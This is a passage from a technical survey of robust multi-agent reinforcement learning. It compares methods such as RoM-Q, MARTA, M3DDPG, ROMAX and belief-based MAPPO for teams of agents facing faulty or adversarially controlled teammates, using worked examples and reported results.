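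The pseudocode is the right version for agents that act at the same time. It is also the only version that needs a linear program, since a defender who knows the attacker's action can look up the best reply. Klima and colleagues' formula for two agents has the same order as the equation. Their footnote describes an all-knowing attacker who moves last, which would lower the value to 4 in the crate game.

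Even the pseudocode solves a separate problem for each set of compromised agents, so it relies on the defenders knowing which agents are compromised, which they may not know in use. With two agents and one attacker this is harmless, since a healthy agent knows that any attack must be on the other. With three agents it can matter. Suppose agent 1 earns 8 for the team by covering for whichever teammate is compromised and 0 by covering for the other one. Each linear program has a value of 8, so RoM-Q backs up 8. If agent 1 can't tell which teammate is compromised, it can guarantee only 4, by covering for each of them half the time.

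Shared randomness is also a problem again with larger teams. The linear program chooses probabilities for the defenders' joint actions, so in the earlier game with two doors it finds a value of 5, which requires a shared coin flip. Separate coin flips can guarantee only 2.5. RoM-Q's stored value may therefore overstate how much protection its agents can provide when they act separately.

The policy that RoM-Q stores is also incomplete. In the example, the worst case is an attack on agent 2, so the pseudocode updates only agent 1's policy for that state and leaves agent 2's unchanged. If agent 2 goes left, the team earns 6 without an attack and at least 5 if the attacker controls either agent. But the update doesn't make agent 2 go left, and if its old policy is to go right, an attacker who controls agent 1 can go up and reduce the value to 2.

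### The load-balancing test

Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on a network of two nodes, each of which can hold up to three tasks. A new task arrives at each node with probability 0.5 at every step. A node can execute a task, pass one to the other node, do both, or do neither. The penalty for executing a task is 4 at node 1 and 1 at node 2, and the penalty for passing one on is 2 at either node. A node receives a reward of 8 for each step in which it does not overflow. An overflow carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 50 steps.

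Waiting saves the cost of executing a task, but it leaves less room for mistakes. If an attacker keeps a full node idle, the node overflows whenever a new task arrives. One such idle step costs 50 on average, while executing a task in time would have cost at most 4. An attacker can also fill a node by making its neighbour pass tasks to it.

The researchers trained Q-learning, minimax-Q and RoM-Q for one million steps without attacks and repeated this 40 times. They then tested each policy for 20,000 steps at several attack probabilities. The attacker controlled one node during each attack. The researchers derived one attack from each method's Q-function and tested every policy against all three, so that each method also faced the attack designed for it.

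| Method | Behaviour without attacks | Behaviour under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest reward; keeps both nodes close to full | Reward drops sharply once attacks exceed 10% of steps |
| Minimax-Q | Slightly lower reward; keeps loads low to medium | Fewer overflows than Q-learning |
| RoM-Q | Slightly lower reward; executes tasks often | Highest reward against all three attacks |

None of the policies overflowed when there was no attack. The two robust methods differ when a node holds a single task. Minimax-Q leaves the node idle, while RoM-Q tends to clear it. When an attack occurred at every step, RoM-Q kept the network in the safe region most of the time, and minimax-Q overflowed significantly more often.

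Performance without attacks drops only slightly, partly because in this network staying safe means executing tasks a little earlier, for a penalty of 1 or 4, while an overflow carries a penalty of 100. In the earlier choice between a risky action worth 10 and a safe one worth 6, planning for constant attacks would lose 4 points per step whenever the partner cooperated.

The attack in the tests isn't always the most harmful one. The attacker chooses a target and an action by assuming that the healthy agent will make the best possible reply, although that agent's policy is fixed. In the up-and-left example, the attacker makes agent 2 go right, which is the most harmful action, and predicts a value of 5. But a team trained by ordinary Q-learning still has agent 1 going up, so the true value is 2 and the attacker has underestimated the damage.

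The attacker can also pick the wrong target. In the crate game, taking A and taking B both have a predicted value of 6. But if the attacker takes A and makes it sort, B still lifts and the team earns 4. If it takes B, A lifts alone and the team earns 0. The tests therefore give an upper limit on how well each policy would do against the worst single attacker. Nisioti and colleagues saw a sign of this short-sightedness when their attacker sometimes executed tasks because doing so immediately reduced the reward, even though it moved a node away from an overflow.

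The study did not compare RoM-Q with the κ operator, so it can't show whether preparing for the worst target is better than preparing for a random one. It shows only that RoM-Q did better than two methods that do neither.

### The cost of checking every set

The number of sets of K agents in a team of N is

N! / (K! (N − K)!).

For each training step, RoM-Q has to solve 2 linear programs for the load-balancing network and 1,140 for three attackers in a team of 20. These counts come from the correct formula. The paper prints N!/(K − N)!, which is undefined when K is smaller than N.

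The Q-function grows even faster because it needs an entry for every joint action in every state. The table below shows the number of joint actions when each agent has five actions.

| Agents | Agents under attack | Sets to check | Joint actions per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 3 | 1,140 | 95 trillion |

Nisioti and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the sets or finding an approximate solution. Either would reduce the number of linear programs, but with 20 agents and three attackers, each program would still have to compute a probability for each of the 763 billion joint actions of the 17 defenders. Larger teams need a Q-function that doesn't list joint actions one by one, and a way to find the dangerous agents with less computation.

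### Learning when to cause a fault

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search over agents with another learner. Its method, MARTA, first appeared under the title *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*. During training only, MARTA adds two components, the Switcher and the Adversary. At each step, the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to fail, and the Adversary chooses what the failing agent does.

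The Adversary may act at random or try to do as much harm as possible. The Switcher tries to lower the team's return but receives a penalty c for every step on which an agent fails, so it learns to cause a fault only if the expected harm is greater than c. In the up-and-left example, the state is worth 10 without a fault and 5 if agent 2 fails in the most harmful way. The Switcher makes agent 2 fail if c is 3, because 5 + 3 is less than 10, but does nothing if c is 6.

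This addresses the excessive caution that a constantly active adversary can cause. The cost c filters out faults that do little harm, however common they are, whereas a low α gives rare faults little weight in the robust target. A designer may find c hard to choose because it depends on the scale of the rewards, so Mguni and colleagues offer a variant with a fixed budget of faults. The number of faults left becomes part of the state, so the Switcher can learn to save them for when they do the most damage.

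In one version of the algorithm, a fault can also last for several steps. After each faulty step, the fault ends with a probability that the researchers set between 0.5 and 0.95, so the average fault lasts from just over 1 step to 2 steps. These faults are much shorter than a motor failure that lasts a whole episode.

For the version with a cost, the backed-up value of a state is the smaller of two quantities:

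min { c + min over i and aᵢ, max over the others' actions, of Q(s, a); max over a of Q(s, a) }.

The first quantity is the value if agent i fails, plus the Switcher's payment, and the second is the value if nobody fails. Mguni and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single value. The argument is essentially the same as for the κ operator, because both quantities shrink the error and taking the smaller one cannot enlarge it.

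Their printed proof contains an extra inequality that is false. It bounds the gap between the two quantities by γ times the gap between two value functions. If the two value functions are identical, this bound is zero, but in the example with c = 3 the quantities are 8 and 10. The contraction still holds because it needs only the separate bounds on each quantity.

The unique value can still exceed the return the team can guarantee. With c = 3, the update gives the example state a value of 8, although the team would earn 5 and never receives the Switcher's payment. The formula also lets the healthy agents choose after the fault, as the RoM-Q equation does. In the crate game, it gives 6 + c for a small c, while robots that must act simultaneously can guarantee only 5.

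Mguni and colleagues extend their convergence results to the budget variant and to Q-functions that are weighted sums of fixed features. They acknowledge that the results do not extend directly to the neural networks in their experiments, where they added MARTA to QMIX and to VDN, which scores a joint action by summing the agents' individual Q-values. Neither QMIX nor VDN has to store a table of joint actions. The Switcher has N + 1 options, or 21 for a team of 20, but it can make only one agent fail at a time. With the same team and limit, RoM-Q with K = 1 would have 20 sets to check, which means that much of the saving comes from not needing the joint-action table.

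The tests covered four kinds of task. In Traffic Junction, cars have to cross a junction without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, agents have to combine their strength to collect food. In Simple Tag, pursuers chase an evader. The fourth kind is StarCraft battles. The table gives the average return and standard deviation under malfunctions, over three training runs.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
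|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| Simple Tag | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 |
| 3 Marines | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| 8 Marines | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 6.05 ± 0.35 | 7.31 ± 0.57 |

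MARTA has the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single row. The largest improvement, 116.7% for VDN with three marines, is one of the least certain because the ordinary VDN teams' returns have a standard deviation larger than their average. The QMIX and VDN columns can't be compared with each other because the fault rates, and sometimes the number of agents, differed. The StarCraft returns are also low. If the rewards have the same scale as in the tests by Lin and colleagues, where a team that won nearly every battle earned 20, most of these teams were still losing.

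To test whether seeing any faults at all in training could explain the improvement, Mguni and colleagues replaced the learned Switcher with one that caused faults at random. In Simple Tag, the team trained with the learned Switcher did much better, so the choice of when and where to cause faults seems to matter there. In Traffic Junction, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections, entrances and exits, where a car that stops responding is most likely to cause a collision. However, MARTA slowed learning. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA finished ahead of ordinary QMIX but received less reward over training as a whole.

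MARTA performed about as well as a method by Li and colleagues, which models a compromised teammate as having a fixed type, when the same agent was at risk of failing in training and in the test. MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step of the test, a condition that suits it because it was trained on brief, shifting faults. It also did better than M3DDPG in Simple Tag when added to MADDPG, so the same Switcher can work with policy-gradient methods.

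## Policy-gradient training against perturbed actions

RoM-Q and the κ operator find the most harmful action by checking each one in a finite list. This is impossible for a robot that can apply any force between −1 and 1 at each of eight joints, and even ten force levels per joint would give 100 million combinations. Policy-gradient methods such as MADDPG don't need a list because they follow the gradient of a critic's score. Worst-case training must also find actions that lower the return, either by training a second network to produce them or by using the critic to search for them.

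### Alternating between the agent and the adversary

Tessler and colleagues begin with problems that have finitely many states, where they can prove that their method works. It is a form of policy iteration, which improves a policy in rounds. In each round of the PR-MDP version:

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent finds its best policy. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, so any standard solver will do.
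2. The adversary looks in each state for the greedy action, the one with the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. It then moves its policy towards that action.

If π̄ is the adversary's policy and g the greedy one, the update is

π̄ ← (1 − η) π̄ + η g,

with η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the adversary switches to the greedy policy at once.

In the earlier example of the robot on the ledge, let α = 0.02, with a return of 10 for the ledge, 8 for the detour and −100 for a fall. The adversary starts with a harmless policy of walking on, so the robot takes the ledge. If η = 1, the adversary then pushes the robot off whenever it gets control at the critical point. This lowers the value of the ledge to 7.8, and the robot takes the detour in the next round. If η = 0.5, the adversary pushes with probability 50% after one update, 75% after two, 87.5% after three and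 about 94% after four. The value of the ledge falls to 8.9, 8.35, 8.08 and 7.94, so the robot switches to the detour only after the fourth update.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the value of the current pair of policies never rises from one round to the next and approaches the best robust value from above. The largest remaining error shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

1 − η + γη.

With γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.9 at η = 1 and 0.99 at η = 0.1. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes up to 22 rounds at η = 1 and up to 230 at η = 0.1. Tessler and colleagues still expect errors in the estimated values to affect the gradual version less, but they leave the proof to future work. They also warn that a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the agent, as happens to the robot after the fourth update.

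The adversary's update is this simple because its most harmful action in the PR-MDP is the same whatever the agent does. In the NR-MDP, and in a team even when the adversary replaces actions, the most harmful action depends on what the agents do, so each update in both cases requires solving a small game in every state.

### Turning the policies into networks

The deep version builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. DDPG trains an actor, a network that outputs one action for each state, and a critic that scores actions. Action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG) adds an adversary network. The critic learns the Q-function of the mixed policy, and training adjusts the actor's action to raise the critic's score and the adversary's action to lower it. Finding the agent's best policy in every round would take too long, so the actor makes N small updates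 for each adversary update.

In the PR-MDP, the actor and the adversary each evaluate the critic's gradient at their own action. In the NR-MDP, both evaluate it at the blended action, which encourages them to compensate for each other.

Suppose a robot earns 1 − (f − 0.5)² for pushing with force f, and α is 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the actor's best choice is 0.5 whatever the adversary does. In the NR-MDP, if the adversary chooses −1, the actor's best reply is about 0.67, which makes the blended force 0.5. The adversary can then switch to 1, and the actor's best reply becomes 0.44. If each keeps replying to the other's latest choice, the actor swings between 0.67 and 0.44 and never settles at 0.56, the fixed force with the highest worst-case reward.

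AR-DDPG has no convergence guarantee in either model, because its networks only approximate the policies and values in the proof. In the NR-MDP it also searches only deterministic policies, although the best policy may be stochastic. Tessler and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic.

### Simulated robots and better clean performance

Tessler and colleagues tested AR-DDPG in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and tuned it on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four values of N from 2 to 20 and three exploration methods, with five training runs each. They then evaluated each policy without an adversary, on robots whose mass differed from that of the training robot.

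The PR-MDP version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and got steadily worse outside that range. The NR-MDP version often did well, but small changes in the settings could radically alter its results. The settings chosen for the other robots were α = 0.1 for both versions, with ten actor updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP.

In most of the tasks, both versions earned more than DDPG, whether the simulator replaced some actions with random ones or left them all unchanged. The gain with unchanged actions is surprising, because the robot on the ledge gives up 2 points of return for safety. Tessler and colleagues propose that training against an adversary acts as implicit regularisation, which discourages the network from learning a policy that works only under very specific conditions.

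To examine this, they kept the robust updates but let the actor alone control the robot during training. The NR-MDP version kept most of its gain, which fits their explanation. The PR-MDP version also needed the adversary's actions in its training data. Exploration may account for part of its gain, because the adversary takes the robot into states the actor would otherwise avoid. On Hopper, the PR-MDP version beat DDPG even with no other exploration noise.

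The PR-MDP version did worse than DDPG on a pole-balancing task, perhaps because an adversary with α = 0.1 makes the pole impossible to balance, or because the settings came from Hopper. Giving the adversary more updates than the actor also lowered performance, although in theory the PR-MDP solution is the same whichever side does the full optimisation. This may be because the actor had fewer updates in that test.

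### People who ignore a government's directives

*Neetyabhas* uses the NR-MDP for a policymaker in a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. Each person uses Q-learning to decide whether to wear a mask, get vaccinated and go shopping. The policymaker chooses when lockdowns and vaccination campaigns start and end, and revises these dates weekly for 100 days. About 10% of the people violate lockdowns.

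The framework extends Tessler and colleagues' method from DDPG to TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. To account for errors in measured infections, some versions also use a Bayesian critic, which represents its weights as probability distributions.

Blending actions is an odd way to model disobedience when the actions are dates. If the policymaker orders a lockdown from day 10, the adversary chooses day 30, and α is 0.1, the blended lockdown starts on day 12 for everyone. In reality, 90% of people might stay at home from day 10 while the rest never do. The policymaker is therefore preparing for a delay rather than a group that refuses to comply.

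Average reward over training did not distinguish the methods, so the researchers compared the peaks and variability of infections, deaths, hospital admissions and poverty. On these measures, a version with only the NR-MDP did best in three of five scenarios, and versions with the Bayesian critic in the other two. Ordinary TD3 had the steadiest training. The researchers repeated each setting only three times and tested with random noise of up to 5%, so the results do not establish how well the policies would withstand organised resistance.

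### Small shifts by every other agent

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu et al., 2019) introduces minimax multi-agent DDPG (M3DDPG), a version of MADDPG that trains each agent as if all the others were working against it. Minimax-Q does the same with a finite set of actions. In M3DDPG, the actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network, so finding the other agents' exact worst-case actions at every update would take too much computation.

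M3DDPG approximates it with one gradient step. When it trains agent i, it calculates how agent i's predicted return changes with each other agent's action, then shifts each of those actions a little in the direction that lowers the prediction. The shift for agent j is

δⱼ = −β ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ,

where β sets the size of the step. (The paper writes it α, but it is not a deviation probability.) The critic's target becomes

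rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a′₁ + δ₁, …, a′ᵢ, …, a′_N + δ_N),

where x′ stands for all the agents' next observations. Agent i's own action does not shift. The same kind of shift applies when agent i updates its actor, so the agent learns an action that still works after the others have moved. At β = 0, the method is ordinary MADDPG.

The size of the shift depends on the scale of the rewards, and Li and colleagues (2019) found that a fixed β could make training very unstable. They therefore divide the gradient by its length, so that every shift has length β, or make the shift proportional to the size of the action. They also found that smaller shifts to teammates' actions improved the policies, although in principle only opponents' actions need shifting.

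A variation on the crate task shows what this training achieves. Robot B holds one end of a crate, and robot A can choose a tight grip, a loose grip or a stand that supports the whole crate. Each unit that B lowers its end reduces the reward by 20 if A chose the tight grip and by 5 if A chose the loose one.

| A's choice | B as planned | B lower by 0.1 | B lower by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight grip | 10 | 8 | −50 |
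| Loose grip | 9 | 8.5 | −6 |
| Stand | 7 | 7 | 7 |

MADDPG favours the tight grip. M3DDPG with shifts of length 0.1 favours the loose grip, which protects A if B's motor is slightly weak. But if B stalls or an attacker drops its end, A needs the stand, which it has no reason to choose when trained only with small shifts. Adding more agents that each shift by 0.1 does not fix this, because many small errors are not equivalent to one agent taking an arbitrary action.

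A larger β covers larger deviations, but the slope at the current action then predicts their damage poorly. The slope can be misleading even over short distances. In the earlier lifting task, the team's reward was 10 − (a − b)² for heights a and b. If both robots lift to 3, the slope is zero and M3DDPG predicts no harmful shift, but the reward would fall by 9 if B stalled at 0. Li and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that their agents explore only the locally worst case and may do badly against opponents with very different strategies.

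M3DDPG's minimax objective can also be too pessimistic in partly or fully cooperative tasks, according to *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019). This is compatible with the weakness above because the method prepares only for small amounts of harm, but does so for every other agent at every step, and a cooperative team rarely faces such constant harm.

Li and colleagues (2019) tested M3DDPG in four games in which simple simulated agents move or communicate, with a team of two or three cooperating agents playing against one adversary. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and evaluated the policies on 2,500 fixed starting arrangements. In all four games, the team scored highest when it had trained with M3DDPG and the adversary with MADDPG, and lowest when the methods were swapped. The researchers then fixed the team's policies and trained a new adversary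 from scratch to minimise the team's reward. Teams trained with M3DDPG again earned more than those trained with MADDPG in every game. These experiments test adversarial policies in the strict sense, but the adversary was always an opponent, and no teammate failed or changed sides.

Later researchers use M3DDPG as a baseline, but with widely different step sizes. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tuned the step size β between 0.00001 and 0.01. *SAJA* (2025) used a step size of 0.001. It also used one critic for the whole team and shifted every agent's next action, including the learner's own, when computing the critic's target. Beating M3DDPG in one study may therefore be weak evidence that a method would beat the version used in another.

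### A lower bound on the damage

Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, keep M3DDPG's objective but replace the gradient step. They argue that the step can miss the most harmful shift and so may overestimate the worst-case value. For example, the critic's lowest value within the permitted shifts might be 7, while the step finds only a shift with a value of 9. An update that raises this estimate to 10 might then leave the true minimum at 7 or lower it.

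ROMAX calculates a number that is certain to be no higher than the minimum. The difficulty lies in the critic's activation functions, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. This bend makes the critic's minimum hard to find. ROMAX replaces the bent line by a triangle that contains it. If the input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output y may be any number that satisfies

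y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, an input of 0 should produce 0, but the relaxed version allows anything from 0 to 0.5. All the constraints are now linear, so a linear program can find the minimum. Because the relaxed critic can produce every output of the original and some others, its minimum cannot be higher than the original's. If the relaxed minimum is 6 in the example above and training raises it to 8, the original critic's minimum is at least 8.

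The bound can be very loose, especially early in training. Sun and colleagues therefore train on a weighted average,

(1 − κ) Q + κ Q̄,

where Q is the critic's ordinary score, Q̄ the lower bound and κ a weight between 0 and 1. They calculate Q̄ with faster methods than a linear program, and each training iteration takes only 1.08 times as long as in MADDPG.

The guarantee applies only to the critic's prediction, which may be wrong, and only to shifts within a small distance of the planned actions, at most 0.1 in the experiments. Although ROMAX handles small shifts more reliably than M3DDPG, it would still favour the loose grip in the grip example.

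Sun and colleagues ran two of the same games. In predator-prey, three slower predators chase one prey. In physical deception, a team of two tries to keep a lone adversary from learning which of two landmarks is the target. Each side played against opponents trained by each of the three methods, with five training runs per method. The table shows each side's average reward per step, summed over the three kinds of opponent.

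| Role | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators | 0.17 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Prey | −2.36 | −2.05 | −1.17 |
| Team of two in deception | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Lone adversary in deception | −2.30 | −2.40 | −1.70 |

ROMAX did best in every role, although its lead for the team of two is smaller than the uncertainty in the baselines' scores. When new predators were trained to exploit a fixed prey, the ROMAX prey also performed best over three runs, and M3DDPG did about as well as MADDPG. Li and colleagues (2019) had found that M3DDPG was consistently better, but in predator-prey they fixed the predators and trained a new prey. Sun and colleagues suspect that M3DDPG's step size needs tuning for each task, which could also explain the difference.

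### Learning the value under attack

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a single-agent method that estimates the worst case without training an adversary network. The adversary adds a disturbance δ to the agent's action at every step, and no component of δ may be larger than ε.

The method learns a second Q-function, Q_adv, which predicts the return if the agent keeps its policy π and the adversary attacks as harmfully as possible from the next step on. The update, or Bellman operator, sets Q_adv(s, a) to

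R(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of E[ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ] ],

where the outer average runs over next states s′ and the inner one over the agent's next actions a′. Suppose the agent will choose 0.5 next and ε is 0.2. If Q_adv is 10 at 0.5 but falls to 6 at 0.3, its lowest value in the permitted range, then with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. An ordinary critic that scored the planned action at 10 would have a target of 10.

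Using Q_adv on both sides of the update makes it possible to plan for attacks that unfold over several steps, such as the hijacked robot's two steps towards blocking a doorway, which an ordinary Q-function would not account for. Nie and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction and that repeated updates converge to the policy's true value against its best adversary. They also prove that choosing a new policy to maximise this value never makes the worst case worse, and that alternating between evaluating and improving the policy leads to an optimal policy. As with AR-DDPG, these proofs require exact calculations, which neural networks cannot provide.

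In practice, the algorithm finds δ by projected gradient descent. It takes several steps that lower Q_adv and returns to the edge of the permitted range whenever a step goes beyond it. This method searches further than M3DDPG's single step but can still miss the minimum.

To add the method to PPO, Nie and colleagues replace the advantage A(s, a) with

ω A(s, a) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, a + δ*),

where δ* is the most harmful disturbance found and ω sets the balance between clean performance and robustness. With ω = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 3 and a Q_adv of 4 under attack scores 3.5. An action with an advantage of 1 and a Q_adv of 8 scores 4.5, so training favours it. In this formula δ* depends on the action the agent has drawn, whereas in the Bellman operator the adversary has to choose before the draw. The PPO version therefore prepares for a slightly better informed adversary than the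 theory does.

The TD3 version has an ordinary objective and a robust one, and their gradients can conflict. Suppose the ordinary critic would change two network weights in the direction (1, 0) and the robust critic in the direction (−1, 1). Their average, (0, 0.5), makes no progress on the ordinary objective. The algorithm therefore uses gradient surgery, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. This leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both objectives.

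Nie and colleagues trained each method at least ten times. They tested the policies without attacks and under four kinds of disturbance. The strongest used a Q_adv trained specifically against the policy being tested. The table compares returns without an attack and under that strongest attack.

| Robot and base method | Base, clean | Robust, clean | Base, attacked | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
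| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | 3,135 | −114 | 523 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,324 | 4,705 | 1,319 | 1,936 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 3,413 | 1,473 | 2,575 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 6,228 | 719 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3,953 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,155 | 3,618 | 621 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 3,228 |

The robust versions have the higher average throughout, but some of the gains are uncertain. Without an attack, the gains over PPO are about as large as the standard errors of the averages. Under attack, the gain with PPO is clear on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah it is smaller than the uncertainty of either average. The protection is also partial, since the robust HalfCheetah policy still loses 73% of its return under the strongest attack.

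These results complicate the claim that adversarial training improves clean performance. Nie and colleagues also trained policies with the PR-MDP and NR-MDP methods and reported the better of the two in each case. Its clean return was only 1,461 on HalfCheetah and 705 on Ant. It came closest to ordinary TD3 on Hopper, where it reached 2,865 and where Tessler and colleagues had tuned their settings. The gains that Tessler and colleagues reported may therefore have depended on that tuning, or on comparison with the older DDPG. A clean gain may not require an adversary, because TD3 with random action noise reached 11,167 on HalfCheetah, although it did slightly worse than ordinary TD3 on the other three robots.

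### What a version for teams would need

A multi-agent version would have to decide whose action the adversary changes. If one agent may deviate freely while the rest follow their policies, the update could become

R(s, a) + γ E[ min over i and āᵢ, of Q_adv(s′, āᵢ, π₋ᵢ(s′)) ],

where āᵢ is any action that agent i can take and π₋ᵢ gives the planned actions of the others. If both warehouse robots plan to lift the crate, the worst single deviation is for B to sort, which leaves a value of 0. RoM-Q would put the value at 5, because it assumes that A can change its policy in response.

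The search would also be harder if an agent could deviate freely. Nie and colleagues trained with disturbances of 0.1 to 0.3, which are small enough for gradient descent to be useful. Gradient descent may stop at the wrong minimum when it searches the agent's whole range of actions, and a choice between discrete actions, such as lifting or sorting, has no gradient to follow.

The proof that each new policy is at least as good as the last would not carry over directly either, because it assumes that only one policy changes at a time. Suppose two robots are waiting at different doors and need to leave together. Either robot could solve the problem by going to the other's door, but if both go, they will still be at different doors.

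The update above lets the adversary pick a different agent at every step, but a hijacked robot normally stays hijacked. To model this persistence, the critic would need the identity of the compromised agent as an input. A simulator can provide it, but the policies would have to infer it from their teammates' actions.

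## Multi-agent PPO with beliefs about which teammate is compromised

Li and colleagues (2023, published at ICLR 2024) add this kind of inference to MAPPO. During an episode, each agent estimates from its own history which teammates are adversarial, and its policy takes the estimate as an extra input.

### Hidden types

Their model, the Bayesian Adversarial Robust Dec-POMDP (BARDec-POMDP), is a Bayesian game. In such a game, chance, which game theorists call nature, first gives each player a type, and the players then act without seeing one another's types. With θᵢ = 0 for a cooperative agent and θᵢ = 1 for an adversarial one, agent i's executed actions throughout the episode follow

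(1 − θᵢ) πᵢ(a | Hᵢ) + θᵢ π̂ᵢ(a | Hᵢ, θ),

where Hᵢ is the agent's history of observations and actions, πᵢ its learned policy, π̂ᵢ the adversary's policy and θ the full list of types. This is the PR-MDP mixture with a deviation probability of either 0 or 1.

The threat model lets the attacker pick the types, but the training objective averages over a fixed prior distribution p(θ). Drawing types at random fits a motor fault better than an attacker. In the earlier up-and-left example, the team's value was 6 if the attacker took agent 1 and 5 if it took agent 2. A prior that makes both equally likely gives an average of 5.5 under attack. An attacker free to choose would always take agent 2 and leave the team with 5, the value RoM-Q plans for.

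### Planning for the average or updating a belief

Li and colleagues contrast policies that are robust *ex ante*, before the agent has seen anything, with policies that are robust *ex interim*, in the light of what it has seen so far. An ex ante policy maximises

E[ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ], with θ drawn from the prior p(θ),

where V_θ(s) is the team's expected return from state s if the types are θ. An ex interim policy maximises the same quantity with θ drawn from p(θ | H), the agent's belief after the history H.

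Bayes' rule supplies the belief. Suppose robot A starts with a belief of 0.3 that B is adversarial. A cooperative B deviates by accident on 5% of steps, and an adversarial B deviates on 80%. If B deviates on the first step, A's belief rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87.

If B cooperates, the belief falls to 0.08. The chance that B deviates on the next step is 70% after a deviation and 11% after cooperation. In the earlier choice between a risky and a safe action, the risky one was better when this chance was below 20%, so A should play safe after a deviation and take the risk after cooperation. If A kept its prior, it would put the chance at 27.5% and play safe either way.

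The difference accumulates over a longer episode. Suppose the same choice repeats for ten steps, the partner is adversarial with probability 0.3, and a cooperative partner never deviates. The risky action gives a reward of 10 or −10, and the safe action gives 6.

| A's policy | Return with a cooperative partner | Return with an adversarial partner | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 100 | −100 at worst | 40 at worst |
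| Always safe | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Risky until a deviation, then safe | 100 | At least 44 | At least 83.2 |
| Knows the type from the start | 100 | 60 | 88 |

An agent that never revises its prior always plays safe, because it values the risky action at 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, less than the 6 it gets from the safe action. The adversary does the most harm to the adaptive policy by deviating on the first step, which leaves A with −10 + 9 × 6 = 44. Each step of delay gives A another 4 points. The adaptive policy expects at least 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 44 = 83.2. This minimum is below 88 because A discovers an adversary only by losing 10 on a step where the safe action would have earned 6. That loss is the same for any episode length.

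A might play safe for a few steps and watch its partner. This works against an adversary that deviates at once, but one that knows A's policy will wait until A first takes a risk and still limit A to 44. Each step of watching also loses A 4 points if its partner is cooperative, or 2.8 points on average.

The gain from 60 to 83.2 comes from responding to the history, which doesn't require a belief. "Risky until a deviation, then safe" is a simple rule that A could adopt before the episode starts. The ex ante policies in the paper may also depend on the history, but they weigh the types by the prior at every step. A planner that compared complete rules for all ten steps would find the better one without calculating a belief. An explicit belief may still help in practice if it is easier for a neural network to learn.

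Li and colleagues class several earlier defences as ex ante, including RoM-Q, although RoM-Q takes the lowest value over the possible targets rather than an average. They prove that equilibria of both kinds exist if the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite and the policies don't change over time. The proof treats replaced actions as uncertain transitions and uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some joint policy is a best response to itself.

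### A critic that includes the belief

The critic needs to value a state differently depending on what the agent believes. The researchers call their update the robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation, after John Harsanyi, who showed in 1967 how to treat missing information about other players as a move by nature. For an executed joint action ā and a belief b, it sets

Q(s, ā, b) = R(s, ā) + γ E[ Q(s′, ā′, b′) ],

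where b′ is the belief after the next observation. The expectation runs over the next state, the types that b′ makes likely and the actions that agents of those types execute. The defenders choose their policies to maximise the result, and the adversary chooses its policy to minimise it.

In the earlier example of the robot whose partner sometimes slips, suppose two steps remain, γ is 0.9 and A takes the risk. If B cooperates, A earns 10 and its belief falls from 0.3, so the risky action is worth about 7.8 on the last step. The target is then 10 + 0.9 × 7.8 ≈ 17. If B deviates, A plays safe on the last step and the target is −10 + 0.9 × 6 = −4.6. If the belief stayed at 0.3, A would play safe on the last step in either case, and the target after cooperation would be only 15.4.

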